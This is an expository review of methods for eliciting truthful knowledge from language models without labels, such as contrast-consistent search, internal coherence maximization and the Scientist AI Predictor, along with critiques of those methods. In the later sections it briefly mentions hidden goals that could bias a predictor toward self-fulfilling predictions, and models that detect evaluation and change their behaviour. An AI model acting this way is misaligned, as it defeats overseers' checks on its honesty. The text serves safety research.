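Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for knowledge inside a language model. They were concerned that models trained to imitate people repeat people's mistakes, and that models trained to please human graders make mistakes the graders can't detect. They therefore ignored the model's written answers and examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

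1. Turn each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Feed both statements to the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that a statement is true. The language model itself does not change.
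5. To answer a new question, average the probability of the "Yes" statement and 1 minus the probability of the "No" statement. Answer "yes" if the result is above .5.

The probe's training minimizes the sum of two penalties, or losses. If p is the probability of the "Yes" statement and q that of the "No" statement, they are:

consistency loss = (p − (1 − q))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p and q)²

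The first enforces complementarity. The second prevents the probe from answering .5 to everything, as these examples show:

| p | q | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7 | .6 | .09 | .36 | .45 |
| .5 | .5 | 0 | .25 | .25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| .7 | .3 | 0 | .09 | .09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss also rewards overconfidence. If the evidence supports a probability of .7, a probe that gives .7 and .3 has a higher loss than one that gives 1 and 0.

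The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort questions into two groups but does not show which group's answer is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires some known answers. They also described a way to choose without known answers.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with wrongly answered questions to mislead the models, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80 percent. All the models were much weaker than today's.

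### Other features that pass the test

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a model's activations other than truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes/no property of a question can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could track whether a question contains an even number of letters. If it gives p = 1 and q = 0 for every question that does, and p = 0 and q = 1 for every question that doesn't, its total loss is 0. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but whether training finds one depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

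Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews that CCS probes were meant to sort into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the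 movie test, for example, it may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

They also found that CCS agreed closely with a standard statistical method that finds the largest source of variation in the activations and ignores consistency. This suggests that the consistency loss contributed little to CCS's accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency rules would help, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and a person's beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the truth. Burns has argued that only a few features would be this consistent, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They disagree about how many sets of beliefs a model represents. A model trained on news from early 1989 might well represent what the Lockerbie investigators believed, and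 a consistency test could not distinguish those beliefs from the truth.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that goes beyond logic. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

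score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

Each log probability measures how likely the model considers a label, given all the other labeled examples. The sum is high when all the labels seem to follow one idea. α, initially 50, sets the weight of this sum.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two claims and their reverses: that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The model associates both honesty and correct code with harmlessness, so the labelling that rates both as more harmless gets the highest score. Unlike CCS, the method therefore also determines which labels mean "true", using the model's associations with the word "harmless".

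The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and repeats three steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the existing labels.
2. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives for the pair and keep the best one.
3. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls, accept the change only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.

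Step 2 is necessary because maximizing the score alone left many contradictions. With α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score no more than a drop in one label's probability from .90 to .86 does.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that models answered correctly after training on different labels. The last column gives CCS results for comparison.

| Task | Other labels used | Accuracy with those labels | ICM | CCS |
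|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | correct answers | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | correct answers | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | one person's opinion | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | correct answers | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

ICM did nearly as well as training on correct answers. On the blog posts, it was right far more often than the five people Wen and colleagues asked, who were right 60 percent of the time. For helpful replies, the "correct" answer was the majority opinion of four people, so the scores in that row measure agreement with human opinion.

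The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Another Claude model did the scoring, so mistakes both models shared would not have lowered the score.

Logical consistency mattered less than the method's name suggests. Without it, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, although on the helpful-replies task the search nearly always gave every example the same label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the success of such methods to regularization, which here means keeping the model close to its original pretrained version so that it does not overfit. On this account, the method brings out answers to which the model already assigns high probability, including any falsehoods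 it learned from its training text.

Wen and colleagues showed that ICM cannot find an idea unless it is already prominent in the model. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, adds that the method does not work with long inputs, because the model has to read many examples at once. Wen and colleagues also expect people to stay involved in setting the principles and checking how the model interprets them.

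### Follow-up tests in 2026

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, found that much simpler methods did almost as well. Giving a model a few examples with random labels was alone enough to close 53 to 93 percent of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Using the model's answers as examples for the next round, and removing contradictions between rounds, closed 83 to 100 percent. The original tests were therefore fairly easy to do well on without an answer key.

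The test of misconceptions also leaked correct answers into the labelling. Its consistency rule forced answers to the same question to share a label if the answer key labelled them alike. One question asks for the largest European city that does not host its country's government. The key gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label, so a model that knows London is a capital can reject all four, even if it is unsure about Saint Petersburg. The leak makes the near-match of 90.9 and 92.0 percent less impressive.

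When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original ICM code on helpful replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that the settings were the same. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but a user without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked.

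With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Using the simpler methods to train on the model's own labels mostly brought no improvement, and accuracy fell to 50–55 percent in some runs. The researchers did not test ICM with the larger dataset.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several related methods, including a cheaper substitute for ICM, under more realistic conditions:

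- Distracting features: Adding a character's opinion to maths problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- Unbalanced data: The researchers trained methods to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, using examples of which 99 or 100 percent were safe. No method that learned from these examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 percent.
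- Questions with no factual answer: In a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

Combining many probes helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of these problems. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently.

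### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues' consistency-adjusted forecaster repaired GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions instead of training the model. One round of repair does not guarantee consistency. For example, the model might give .50 for a question, .60 for a rewording and .70 for a rewording of that rewording. The forecaster uses the second answer to change the first to about .55, and the third to change the second to about .65. The first two answers still differ by .10.

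Further rounds, up to four, made the forecaster more consistent on the rules it used, most of all on negation, but not reliably more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy across models therefore does not imply that making one model more consistent will improve its forecasts. The evidence covers only one small model and a few rules, because each extra round requires more queries.

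Andrews and Sarkar propose training models to be consistent. Training usually rewards each answer separately, so it does not penalize contradictions between answers. They suggest rewarding related answers as a group and penalizing each group by the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against it. A computer can calculate this profit exactly, so no second model has to estimate it. They also suggest rewarding reasoning that considers related events. They have not tested these proposals.

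The penalty would not discourage dogmatism. In the stock-return test, a model that was certain of a return between 0 and 1 standard deviations would have a guaranteed profit of zero. If returns followed a normal distribution, its average Brier score would be about .38, compared with .20 to .22 for the 15 real models. On questions with known outcomes, training on the Brier score would penalize both dogmatism and incoherence, since every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total score. A separate coherence reward is therefore most useful on unresolved questions, but there it would not penalize dogmatic answers.

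### The Scientist AI objective

LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organization, wants to build an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central component, a Predictor that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Training removes inconsistencies between these probabilities, but the Predictor must also approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data. As Potash notes, the posterior is the only set of answers that minimizes the training objective. A coherent set of answers that the data do not support therefore cannot achieve the minimum loss, although it can in CCS.

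*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of Scientist AI, explains why a single right answer matters. If several answers satisfied the objective equally well, hidden goals in the system could influence which one it gave, for example by favouring a prediction that would help make itself true. If a question asks for the probability of A given a contradictory condition C, the formula P(A and C) / P(C) gives 0 / 0, so any answer is allowed. The designers therefore need to keep such conditions out of the questions.

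The design also addresses the problem of learning Alice's opinion. It records most texts as claims that someone made, with the source and date, and treats the content of each claim as a hypothesis. A newspaper report from January 1989 that blamed the PFLP-GC for the Lockerbie bombing would count as evidence that the newspaper blamed the group. The Predictor would separately estimate the probability that the group was responsible. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting texts this way but do not provide an algorithm.

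In Bengio and colleagues' design, the effects of a prediction on the world never influence training or the choice between Predictors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare to begin with and that training would not directly reward them.

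The proof concerns hidden goals, not honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are misleading, and a Predictor that reported that posterior would still meet its training objective perfectly.

### Safeguards and their costs

Asking related questions in separate sessions prevents a model from reading one answer and calculating the next from it. Andrews and Sarkar tested models this way, as did Potash. It requires more queries, but Potash's 1,590 prompts per model cost only $4 to $70 for six of the seven models. Asking related questions together made one model almost perfectly coherent, and users lose that benefit if a developer also trains or deploys the model with separate sessions. Separate sessions also don't stop a model from answering every question about "not A" by estimating the probability of A and subtracting it from 1.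 That may be a sensible method, but both answers then rest on a single judgment, so their agreement is no extra evidence that the judgment is right.

Developers can make the related questions harder to anticipate. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or training a second model to write checks that the first is likely to fail. The second model makes training more expensive, and someone has to verify that its questions have the intended logical relation, or training would penalize correct answers. It may also be hard to keep the checks unpredictable. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

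Testing a model on types of checks that were kept out of training shows whether it has become more consistent in general or has only learned particular rules. This is how Paleka and colleagues found that their forecaster's gains did not carry over from one rule to another. A developer who reserves a check gives up any improvement that training on it might have brought. The check also loses its independence if the developer repeatedly releases whichever version does best on it. Neither reserved checks nor those used in training can detect false answers that are consistent with one another.

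Mixing in questions with known answers is the only one of these safeguards that penalizes falsehoods directly. It requires reliable answers, which are usually available only for easier questions than those the developer cares about. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on both the CCS loss and correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, such as which of two is larger. The probe still sorted political statements by their leaning when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Training on the labelled comparisons alone worked better for detecting malicious commands. The resulting probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 percent of the time in the larger model, but only 67 percent of the time in the smaller one.

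Harder questions with known answers might work better, but they can leave it unclear whether a model has learned to report what is true or what experts believe. If the experts were right about every question in the training set, either rule produces the same answers and receives the same reward. Questions on which experts agreed but were later proved wrong would distinguish the two rules. Such questions are scarce, and they are useful only if the model has not seen the corrected answers.
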